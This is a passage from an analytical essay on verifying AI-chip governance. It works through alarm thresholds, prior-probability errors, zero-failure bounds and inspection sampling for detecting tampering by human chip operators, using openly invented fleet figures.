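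An alarm can lead to an inexpensive step, such as a second test, before an inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends combining imperfect tools so that they make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose the verifier in the invented fleet sends an inspector only after a chip fails two different tests, each with 92% detection and a 0.5% false alarm rate. If the tests fail independently, the combined detection probability is 85% and the false alarm rate is 0.0025%, or 25 chips a year. A single test with a stricter cutoff detected less, 82%, and produced more false alarms, 1,000 a year. Even if one in ten false alarms on the first test came from a fault that also triggered the second, there would be about 500 false alarms a year. The 0.1% limit therefore applies to the alarms that reach an inspector, and the first test can be more sensitive.

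Later steps need physical access. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors inside a data center can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet. The IAEA's procedures provide a model for these steps too. When a seal is broken, inspectors measure the material to check whether any is missing, because someone may have broken the seal by accident or in an emergency. If they find a falsified item in a sample, they draw up a further sampling plan. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can consult the state and then seek a special inspection, which would give inspectors access to more places and information.

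The agency can also withhold a clean conclusion about a state without accusing it of anything, an outcome missing from Cankaya's two endings. It gives a clean conclusion only after resolving all the anomalies and questions it has identified. A chip verifier could do the same with an operator whose alarms remained unexplained, and perhaps hold back new chips until it had an answer. Without a deadline, though, an operator could avoid a finding of tampering by keeping the evidence ambiguous.

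## How much a wrong prior costs

A verifier that only limits its false alarms never needs a prior for the tampering rate. This is more valuable the more harm a wrong prior would do. We can calculate that harm because the prior affects alarms only by helping to set how suspicious a reading must be before the verifier acts on it.

### The cheapest threshold

Suppose a chip gives an odd reading, and let p be the probability of tampering after the verifier has taken that reading into account. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a tampered chip. If the verifier raises an alarm, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × M. It should raise the alarm when doing nothing costs more, which means when:

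p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Writing π for the prior and rearranging gives the rule:

likelihood ratio > (F ÷ M) × (1 − π) ÷ π

No other rule has a lower expected cost. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) gives a more general version in which correct decisions also have costs. In that version, F is how much more it costs to flag a clean chip than to leave it alone, and M is how much more it costs to ignore a tampered chip than to catch it.

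To turn the rule into a threshold, take the suspicion scores used earlier, which are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 for clean chips. Let d be the average score for tampered chips, so that a better test has a larger d. The likelihood ratio of a score s is the height of the tampered chips' bell curve at s divided by the height of the clean chips' curve:

e^(−(s − d)²/2) ÷ e^(−s²/2) = e^(ds − d²/2)

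Setting this equal to the right side of the rule and taking logarithms gives the threshold t:

t = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(F ÷ M) × (1 − π) ÷ π]

When tampering is rare, dividing π by ten makes the quantity in square brackets about ten times larger, which adds ln 10, or 2.3, to its logarithm. A tenfold error in the prior therefore moves the threshold by 2.3/d standard deviations, which is 0.58 if d is 4 and 1.15 if d is 2.

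### A tenfold error in the invented fleet

In the earlier examples, a needless inspection cost $20,000 and a missed chip cost $1 million, a ratio of 50. But an alarm can first lead to a cheaper step, such as a technician running a second remote check. Suppose this check costs $1,000, so a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. Suppose also that d is 4 and that operators have tampered with 1 chip in 10,000. All of these figures are invented.

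If the verifier assumes the correct prior, the formula puts the threshold at 2.58. This is the test used throughout, with a false alarm rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of about 7.7%. Measured in false alarms, its expected cost per chip is:

0.9999 × 0.005 + 0.0001 × 0.077 × 1,000 ≈ 0.013

The table repeats the calculation for a verifier that assumes a different prior while the true rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

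| Assumed prior | Alarm above | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Expected cost per chip (in false alarms) | Cost for a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.42 | 7.8% | 0.5% | 0.078 | $78 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.025 | $25 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 2.58 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 0.013 | $13 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.15 | 0.08% | 20% | 0.021 | $21 million |
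| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.73 | 0.01% | 39% | 0.039 | $39 million |

A prior that is twice or half the true rate raises the cost by only 6% or 7%. A tenfold error roughly doubles the cost, and a hundredfold error multiplies it by three to six.

Varshney and Varshney explain this geometrically. For a fixed threshold, the expected cost is a straight line when plotted against the true tampering rate. The lowest achievable cost is a curve, and the line touches it where the true rate equals the assumed prior. The gap between them is small near that point and widens further away. They also prove that the expected cost has a single minimum as the assumed prior varies, so a larger error in the same direction always raises the expected cost.

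*Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamics in a Social Network of Bayesian Decision Makers* (2013) argues that this extra cost is the right measure of how far apart two priors are. The priors 0.01% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but confusing them costs the fleet $65 million.

A verifier with no test would miss all 100 tampered chips, at a cost of $100 million, which is more than the highest cost in the table. The evidence from treaties and smuggling left the operator rate uncertain by a factor of 500, from 0.02% to 10%. An estimate at the geometric mean of that range would be wrong by a factor of 22 at most. If the verifier knew the affected share, an error of that size would make the test cost two to three times as much as necessary.

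In the table, overestimates are more expensive than underestimates because the true rate in the example is low. If operators had tampered with 1 chip in 100, a verifier that assumed 1 in 10,000 would lose an extra $650 million, ten times what it loses by making the opposite mistake. The calculation also holds the tampering rate fixed, although operators may tamper more or less depending on the threshold.

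### When the evidence is weak

A small experiment gives some idea of realistic values for d. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of a microcontroller, a much simpler chip than a GPU, while it ran an encryption program. They trained a model only on recordings of the original firmware, then used it to score recordings of altered firmware.

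At a false alarm rate of 1%, the model flagged 93.2% of the recordings from firmware with four alterations at once. If the scores are roughly normal, d is about 3.8. For an alteration that flipped a single bit of the output, the model flagged only 53%, which implies a d of about 2.4. It flagged none of the recordings from firmware with a hidden command that the test program never called. Thummala and colleagues made all the recordings on one microcontroller in one session, so d would probably be smaller for chips of different ages in different data centers.

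With d at 2 and everything else unchanged, the table looks like this:

| Assumed prior | Alarm above | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Expected cost per chip (in false alarms) | Cost for a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −0.16 | 56% | 1.6% | 0.564 | $564 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 0.175 | $175 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 0.072 | $72 million |
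| 1 in 100,000 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% | 0.091 | $91 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.45 | under 0.001% | 99% | 0.099 | $99 million |

With the correct prior, this test saves $28 million compared with no test. If the prior is ten times too high, using the test loses $75 million compared with no test, so the verifier would do better without it. If the prior is ten times too low, the test saves only $9 million.

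The assumed prior also largely determines how much tampering the verifier finds. The verifier catches 84 of 100 tampered chips when the prior is ten times too high, but only 10 when it is ten times too low. With d at 4, the drop is smaller, from 98 to 80.

The hidden command is the extreme case. If tampering doesn't affect the score at all, every reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the decision depends only on the prior. Under the rule, the verifier should check every chip if the prior is above about 1 in 1,000 and none if it is below.

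A verifier can rely less on the prior by improving the test. Scher and Thiergart think it is easy to check that nobody has modified a chip if the chip is built to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves visible traces. If such a design raised d from 4 to 6, the cost for the fleet would fall from $13 million to $0.8 million with the correct prior. A tenfold error in the prior would raise the new cost to at most $1.5 million, still far less than the original test would cost with a correct prior. The saving is about $12 per chip per year under these invented costs, which might pay for a simple seal but not for an expensive enclosure.

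### The cost ratio is just as uncertain

The formula relies on two guesses, the prior and the ratio of M to F, which affect the threshold in almost the same way. Overstating the harm of a miss tenfold leads to the same threshold as overstating the prior tenfold, and causes the same extra loss. Overstating both tenfold is equivalent to a hundredfold error in the prior. If the verifier sets one ten times too high and the other ten times too low, the errors cancel and it gets the right threshold by luck.

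With d at 4 and the correct prior, a ratio of 50 puts the threshold at 3.32. The verifier then gets about 440 false alarms a year and catches 75 of the 100 tampered chips. A ratio of 20,000, which would fit $20 million of harm and a $1,000 check, lowers the threshold to 1.83, and the verifier gets about 34,000 false alarms and catches 98 or 99 tampered chips. Two officials who agreed about how common tampering is could still want plans that differ this much if they disagreed about this ratio.

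The verifier can estimate F from technicians' wages and the time honest operators lose. M is much harder to estimate because the harm depends on what the operator does with the chip. The verifier can also easily count costs inconsistently, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* discusses how to avoid costs that are "economically incoherent". For example, counting $1 million of harm as the cost of a miss, and also counting the prevention of that harm as a $1 million benefit of a correct alarm, would double M.

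A fixed cost per missed chip may be the wrong model. If an operator has tampered with 100 chips and the verifier mainly wants to identify the operator, catching one chip is enough. Even with the 39% miss rate in the last row of the first table, the verifier would almost certainly catch at least one, provided the misses are independent. Assuming too low a prior would then cost much less than the table shows. But an operator that has found a way to fool the test will probably use it on every chip, so the verifier may miss all 100.

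### Which prior to use when several are plausible

The formula needs a single prior, but the verifier may find several plausible. The verifier should set the threshold for the arithmetic mean of the plausible rates, weighting each rate by how likely it considers that rate to be. Only this average matters, because the expected cost of any threshold is linear in the true rate. Varshney and Varshney reach this result when they work out which single value should represent a group of priors.

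The three experts put the share of tampered chips at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 0.34% and the geometric mean is 0.01%. If the verifier thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and d is 4, its expected cost is $81 million when it sets the alarm for a prior of 0.34% and $265 million when it sets it for 0.01%. The lower prior costs more because the verifier would miss far more tampered chips if the 1 in 100 estimate were right.

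A verifier can cut the cost further by dividing the fleet into groups and setting a threshold for each. Suppose that operators have tampered with 1 in 1,000 of the older chips and 1 in 100,000 of the newer ones, and that each type makes up half the fleet (invented figures). The best single threshold costs $32 million a year. Separate thresholds for the two types cost $24 million, a quarter less.

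Varshney and Varshney show that if a decision maker sorts one population into fewer groups than another, its errors about the first population do more harm on average, even when the two populations are equally honest. They use this to model racial bias in the decisions of referees and police officers. A verifier could develop a similar bias if it sorted operators in its own country into detailed risk groups but put all foreign operators into one.

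### An alarm needs a rougher prior than an accusation

A threshold set with a poor prior still works fairly well when the test is good, but the probability that an alarm is right depends heavily on the prior. With the threshold fixed at 2.58, moving the prior from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises that probability from 0.2% to 16%. When tampering is rare, the probability grows almost in proportion to the prior.

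A $1,000 check is worthwhile if the probability of tampering is above about 0.1%, because at that probability the expected harm of ignoring the alarm reaches $1,000. For the average alarm, the probability is above that threshold under either prior, so the verifier can send the technician without settling which prior is right.

Now suppose that an inspector opens the server and finds marks on the chip's enclosure. The marks are independent of the score and, to use an invented figure, 1,000 times as likely if somebody tampered with the chip as if nobody did. The table shows the probability that the operator tampered with the chip.

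| Prior | After the alarm | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 99.5% |

If the verifier accused every operator in this position, about one accusation in three would be wrong at the lowest prior and about one in 200 at the highest, even though the evidence against each operator would be identical. A court or treaty body that wanted 95% certainty could not tell from the marks and the alarm alone whether it had reached that standard.

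Computer security has the same problem, because few users of a network are intruders. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that when intruders are rare, responding to every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and that the rate they need may be too low to achieve. In the invented fleet, a test that caught 92% of tampered chips would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 11,000 for just half of its alarms to be right.

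Raising the threshold may not solve the problem, because some faults look exactly like tampering. If 1 clean chip in 1,000 has such a fault, no score can have a likelihood ratio above 1,000. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, even the highest score then gives a probability of tampering of at most about 9%. The normal curves leave out these faults, so they overstate how strongly an extreme score indicates tampering.

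*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a real case of this limit. To detect hidden AI training, its monitor compares the current that a GPU draws with recordings of the work its operator has declared. Undeclared work unrelated to AI scored as high as hidden training, so a higher score was not stronger evidence of training. The paper treats an alarm as an anomaly for inspectors to investigate, because the operator may have departed from its declaration by mistake or out of necessity.

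### The prior implied by a fixed threshold

A critic of the Neyman-Pearson approach could say that a verifier with a fixed false alarm rate relies on a prior without admitting it. Take the limit of 0.1%, which matched 1,000 inspections a year and put the threshold at 3.09. Solving the threshold formula for the prior, with d at 4, gives:

(F ÷ M) × (1 − π) ÷ π = e^(4 × (3.09 − 2)) ≈ 78

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, (1 − π) ÷ π is about 78,000. The verifier behaves like one that believes operators have tampered with about 1 chip in 78,000 and minimizes the total harm from misses and false alarms.

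Defenders of the fixed limit can fairly reply that the threshold implies only a combination of the prior and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold implies a prior of about 1 in 3,900, and if it is as bad as 20,000, about 1 in 1.6 million. Two parties with very different priors can therefore accept the same threshold, as long as they also disagree about how bad a miss is. The implied prior also changes with the inspection budget. If the verifier could do 2,000 inspections, the limit would rise to 0.2% and the implied prior to about 1 in 34,000, although nobody would have learned anything about operators.

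Kimpson's results suggest that the choice of threshold may matter little if the evidence is strong. He set his threshold from recordings of declared work, without a prior. When he varied the target false alarm rate for a single reading from 1% to 10%, the monitor still detected all 188 test episodes of hidden training. The experiment used one GPU and a small model, and he did not adapt the methods of hiding training to his monitor. He also found that an operator could blind the monitor by running training while the verifier made the recordings, so a verifier that uses no prior still has to know what honest behavior looks like.

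The reply shows that a fixed threshold doesn't imply an accusation, but not that the choice of threshold is neutral. Whoever funds 1,000 inspections instead of 2,000 has decided how much tampering is worth finding.

The cost of that decision depends on the true rate. If operators have tampered with 1 chip in 100,000, the 0.1% limit costs only slightly more than the best threshold. At 1 in 10,000, the limit costs $19 million, compared with $13 million for the best threshold, and at 1 in 1,000 it costs $182 million, compared with $45 million. In the last case, though, the verifier would receive about 1,800 alarms instead of the 1,000 it had planned for, and its inspectors would find tampering behind nearly half of them.

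## How quickly inspections can replace the first estimate

A wrong prior costs money only until inspections correct it. If tampering is rare, most inspections will find nothing, so how quickly they correct the prior depends on how much a verifier can learn from clean results. In the examples below, inspectors always detect tampering unless a lower detection probability is given.

### The rule of three

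Suppose the verifier picks n chips at random from the fleet and finds no tampering. If operators have tampered with a share p of all chips, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

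By the *rule of three*, the upper bound on the tampering rate after 3,000 clean chips is 0.1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no complications.

A clean sample doesn't mean the rate is zero. If operators had tampered with 1 chip in 10,000, 3,000 random inspections would still find nothing 74% of the time. A verifier that insists on a clean sample can also fail a fleet that meets the standard. To show that a rate is below 1%, a verifier needs 299 clean results in a row. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a fleet with a true rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of producing them.

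The bound also has to allow for tampering that inspectors miss. If they recognize only half of the tampered chips they examine, the bound doubles to 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.5), or 0.2%, and the verifier needs 6,000 clean chips to get back to 0.1%. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers who find no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

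### From a bound to an estimate

To set an alarm threshold, the verifier needs the expected tampering rate, not an upper bound. A Bayesian estimate provides one. The usual starting point is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which carries the same information as having already found a tampered chips among a + b. After n clean chips, the expected rate is:

a ÷ (a + b + n)

A uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and gives an estimate of 1 ÷ 3,002, or about 0.033%. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another common choice for someone with little information, gives about 0.017%. The estimates differ by a factor of two, even though both priors are meant to be neutral. Both also put half their probability on tampering rates above 50%, which nobody believes about governed chips.

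*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends basing the prior on existing knowledge. In its example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for medical scans without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. With a prior based on the older agent's known risk of 0.15%, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%. For chips, if a prior tampering rate of 1 in 10,000 had the weight of 10,000 earlier inspections, 3,000 clean inspections would lower the estimate only to 1 in 13,000.

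Using the upper bound as a prior would be unfair to operators, even though it may seem cautious. With the test used throughout, an alarm has a 16% chance of being right if the prior is the upper bound of 0.1%, compared with 6% if it is the uniform estimate of 0.033%. Winkler and colleagues describe a real case in which using an upper bound had the opposite effect, making a positive result look less likely to be right. A newborn girl was the first baby to test positive in a screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. Bayes' rule gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder when they used the upper bound on the false alarm rate, and 5.3% when they used the expected rate.

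The rule of three also puts an upper bound on the underlying rate of tampering, not on the number of tampered chips in the next sample. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) suggests a "Rule of Four" for that number. After finding no tampering in 3,000 chips, a verifier should not be too surprised to find up to four tampered chips in the next 3,000.

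### Updating a prior that is only partly agreed

Parties that can't agree on a whole prior may still agree on a statement such as "we are 90% confident that operators have tampered with at most 1 chip in 10,000". *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only such statements. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), researchers developed it to work out what engineers can claim about safety-critical software that has run without failing. The analyst considers every prior that fits the statement, updates each one with the test results, and reports the most pessimistic result.

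Before any inspections, the worst prior that fits the example puts the other 10% of its probability on a fleet in which every chip has been altered. The expected tampering rate is then about 10%. After 3,000 clean inspections, that prior no longer gives a high estimate, because such a fleet could not have passed them. The worst prior now puts 90% of its probability on exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10% on about 1 in 2,200, which gives an expected rate of 0.011% after the inspections. Further clean inspections can't lower the worst-case estimate below 0.01%, because the statement is consistent with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. To go lower, the parties would also have to agree on a statement about lower rates.

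The method can require many inspections if the parties agree on very little. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many successful runs a program needs before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle its next 46 tasks. With a uniform prior, the program needs 4,602 runs. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the program can need 46,861.

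The parties must specify at least three ranges. With only two, as in the chip example, a single tampered chip would raise the worst-case estimate to 100%, and no number of clean inspections could lower it again. The parties should therefore agree on a third range before anyone finds a tampered chip.

Salako and Muhammad's calculation treats each result as independent, but results from chips that belong to the same operator are not. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can matter a lot.

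### Counting operators instead of chips

Suppose the verifier spreads 3,000 inspections evenly over the invented fleet's 50 operators, or 60 each. If an operator has tampered with 0.5% of its chips, the chance that all 60 are clean is 0.995⁶⁰, or 74%, so inspectors catch it only 26% of the time. With an operator rate of 2%, a clean result lowers the probability that this operator is tampering to:

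(0.02 × 0.74) ÷ (0.02 × 0.74 + 0.98) ≈ 1.5%

The verifier has done enough inspections to put a bound of 0.1% on the chip rate but has learned very little about the operator. To have a 95% chance of catching the operator if it is tampering, inspectors would need to examine about 600 of its chips. A clean result would lower the estimated chance that it is tampering from 2% to 0.1%. Doing this for all 50 operators would take 30,000 inspections, which would cost $600 million at the invented price of $20,000 each used earlier.

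Sixty inspections are much more informative about large-scale tampering:

| Affected share (f) | Chance that 60 inspections catch the operator | Probability of tampering after a clean result, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (10 chips) | 3% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% (100 chips) | 26% | 1.5% |
| 5% (1,000 chips) | 95% | 0.09% |
| 50% (10,000 chips) | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Veterinarians face the same problem when they test herds for disease. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* describes a plan to test 3,000 deer and related animals, 30 in each of 100 sampling units. If every test were negative, the 95% upper bound on the share of all animals infected would be 0.1%. The bound would be 3% for the share of units with any infection, and 10% for the share of animals infected within a single unit.

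The loss of information depends on how similar chips from the same operator are. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a formula for the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the sample needed:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of chips inspected per operator, and ρ measures how similar chips from the same operator are, from 0 (no more alike than chips from different operators) to 1 (identical). If 2% of operators tamper with 0.5% of their chips, ρ is about 0.005 and 3,000 inspections provide as much information as about 2,300 independent ones. If 0.02% of operators tamper with half their chips, ρ is about 0.5 and the same inspections provide as much information as about 100 independent ones.

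The operator rate is even harder to learn, because there are only 50 operators. The table shows the chance that a year of inspections finds nothing, for operator rates across the range that the treaty and smuggling records support. The affected share is assumed to be 0.5%.

| Operator rate (q), per year | Clean year with 60 inspections each | Clean year with 600 inspections each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 0.7% |
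| 2% | 77% | 38% |
| 0.2% | 97% | 91% |
| 0.02% | 99.7% | 99% |

A clean year with 600 inspections per operator is strong evidence against a rate of 10%. It barely helps distinguish 0.2% from 0.02%, so the first estimate would still matter for years at the low end of the range. Even if inspectors caught every tampering operator, the verifier would need about 150 clean operator-years, or three years of the whole fleet, to put a 95% upper bound of 2% on the rate. *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* needed 315 of Sweden's more than 14,000 sheep herds to have 95% confidence of detecting an infection present in 1% of herds.

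### Why repeated clean results may not build confidence

Nigeria detected no cases of wild poliovirus for 23 months from August 2014. A modeling study using data up to March 2015 estimated an 84% chance that the virus was gone. In July 2016, the virus turned up in Borno, a state where conflict had made some areas inaccessible.

Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same period in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*. They started from a 50% chance that the virus was gone and estimated that surveillance had a 5% to 9% chance of detecting it in any month if it was still circulating. After 23 months without a detection, they put the chance that it was gone at 85%. For August 2020, when officials certified Nigeria free of the virus, they put it at 98%.

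They regard both results as consistent with what happened. An 85% estimate allows for a 15% chance of being wrong, but two outcomes are a weak test of a probability, and they knew both in advance. They also report that a less strict definition of elimination would have given high confidence by mid-2015, while the virus was still spreading. The more useful lesson for chips is that good average surveillance can hide a local gap. The number of paralysis cases reported for testing, the standard measure of surveillance quality, stayed well above target in most districts, but there was a gap in surveillance where the virus was still spreading.

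Clean results also lose value because an honest operator can start tampering later. Let i be the chance that it starts in a given year and s the chance that a year's inspections catch it. If tampering continues until inspectors find it, the probability that the operator is tampering just before each inspection approaches:

i ÷ s

*An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus* uses the same ratio to calculate the maximum confidence that repeated negative results can provide. With i at 2% and s at 26%, the ratio is 7.7%. Even if every inspection is clean, the estimate for an operator would rise from 1.5% after one year to about 5.5% after ten, because each year adds more risk than the inspections remove. If inspectors examined 600 chips a year instead, the estimate would stay near 0.1% after each clean inspection.

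The verifier has to guess i. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, on a disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, initially used 1% and 5% a year for i because no full risk assessment existed. The disease reappeared in Georgia in March 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak.

### Designing inspections to learn the rate

A verifier can learn faster if it reserves some inspections for chips chosen at random and reports those results separately from the results of targeted inspections. Like checks on suspicious chip buyers, targeted inspections greatly overstate the rate. In the invented fleet, the annual test produces 5,092 alarms, of which 92 are correct. Suppose inspectors examine 900 of the flagged chips, chosen at random, and 100 unflagged ones. They would expect to find about 16 tampered chips, all among the flagged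 ones. That is 1.6% of the 1,000 chips inspected, or 160 times the true rate.

Estimating the flagged and unflagged chips separately gives a much better answer. Finding 16 tampered chips among 900 flagged ones implies about 91 among all the flagged chips. The 100 unflagged chips were all clean, but that only puts an upper bound of 3% on tampering in the rest of the fleet, which is too loose to measure the few cases the test misses. Inspecting 100 chips would still probably reveal a method that defeated the test on a large scale. If operators had used such a method on 5% of the unflagged chips, the chance of finding at least one of those chips would be over 99%.

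The random inspections should cover every operator, including those with good records. Random selection also doesn't imply that an operator is under suspicion. But it requires a complete list of chips, and operators should submit their lists before the draw so that they can't leave out the selected chips. Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras if governments gave them access.

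The verifier can measure the detection probability by planting test cases. Its engineers would alter some chips with the operator's consent, without telling the inspectors which ones. If inspectors found all 20 planted chips, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, that the detection probability is at least 86%. If they found 10, the 95% interval would run from about 27% to 73%, and the upper bound on the tampering rate after 3,000 clean chips would be between 0.14% and 0.37%. Nigeria's experience suggests planting cases at the sites that are hardest to inspect, since an average from well-run data centers could hide poor detection elsewhere. Having outside teams design some of the alterations would also help, because inspectors may recognize their own colleagues' methods.

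Verifiers can shorten the wait by pooling their results. Four verifiers with 50 operators each would collect 150 operator-years in nine months, while a single verifier would need three years. They would have to count tampering the same way, report clean inspections as well as cases, and recognize when two company names belong to one operator. Pooling also assumes that the operators are similar. A combined rate for commercial cloud providers and military laboratories could be wrong for both. Governments that hide violations by their allies would bias the total downward, so the verifiers might need an independent body to check the individual records and publish only the totals.

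### Operators that wait, hidden methods and changing rates

A clean record under heavy inspection doesn't show how operators will behave when inspections are reduced. Suppose the verifier examines 600 chips per operator for three years, finds nothing, and cuts the number to 60. For an operator that would tamper with 0.5% of its chips and lose $200 million if caught, the expected penalty falls from $190 million to $52 million. If tampering is worth $100 million to the operator after costs, it has good reason to comply for three years and then start tampering. The verifier can reduce this risk by keeping a permanent minimum of random inspections and not announcing when it will relax the rest.

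Inspections can't reveal a method that inspectors can't see, no matter how many are done. Suppose an operator has a 2% chance of tampering and, if it does, a 20% chance of using such a method. Unlimited clean inspections would lower the probability of tampering only to about 0.4%. Planted tests don't help either. Baker and colleagues recommend combining technical checks with whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The last three could reveal a hidden method because the people who use it know about it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs fairly simple to set up, but the programs' effectiveness is unclear and depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are.

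Old results also become less relevant as prices and politics change. A new export ban could double the resale value of a chip in a month, and a diplomatic crisis could change a government's willingness to cheat. One simple correction is to halve the weight of past inspections every year. With 50 operators and perfect inspections, the verifier's evidence would then never be worth more than 100 operator-years:

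50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the operator rate could never fall below about 3%, even after decades without a case. Halving the weight of old results is an arbitrary choice, and a verifier in a stable market could discount them more slowly. After a sudden change, such as a working tampering method going on sale, the verifier should discard most of its clean record and return to an estimate based on incentives and comparable cases.
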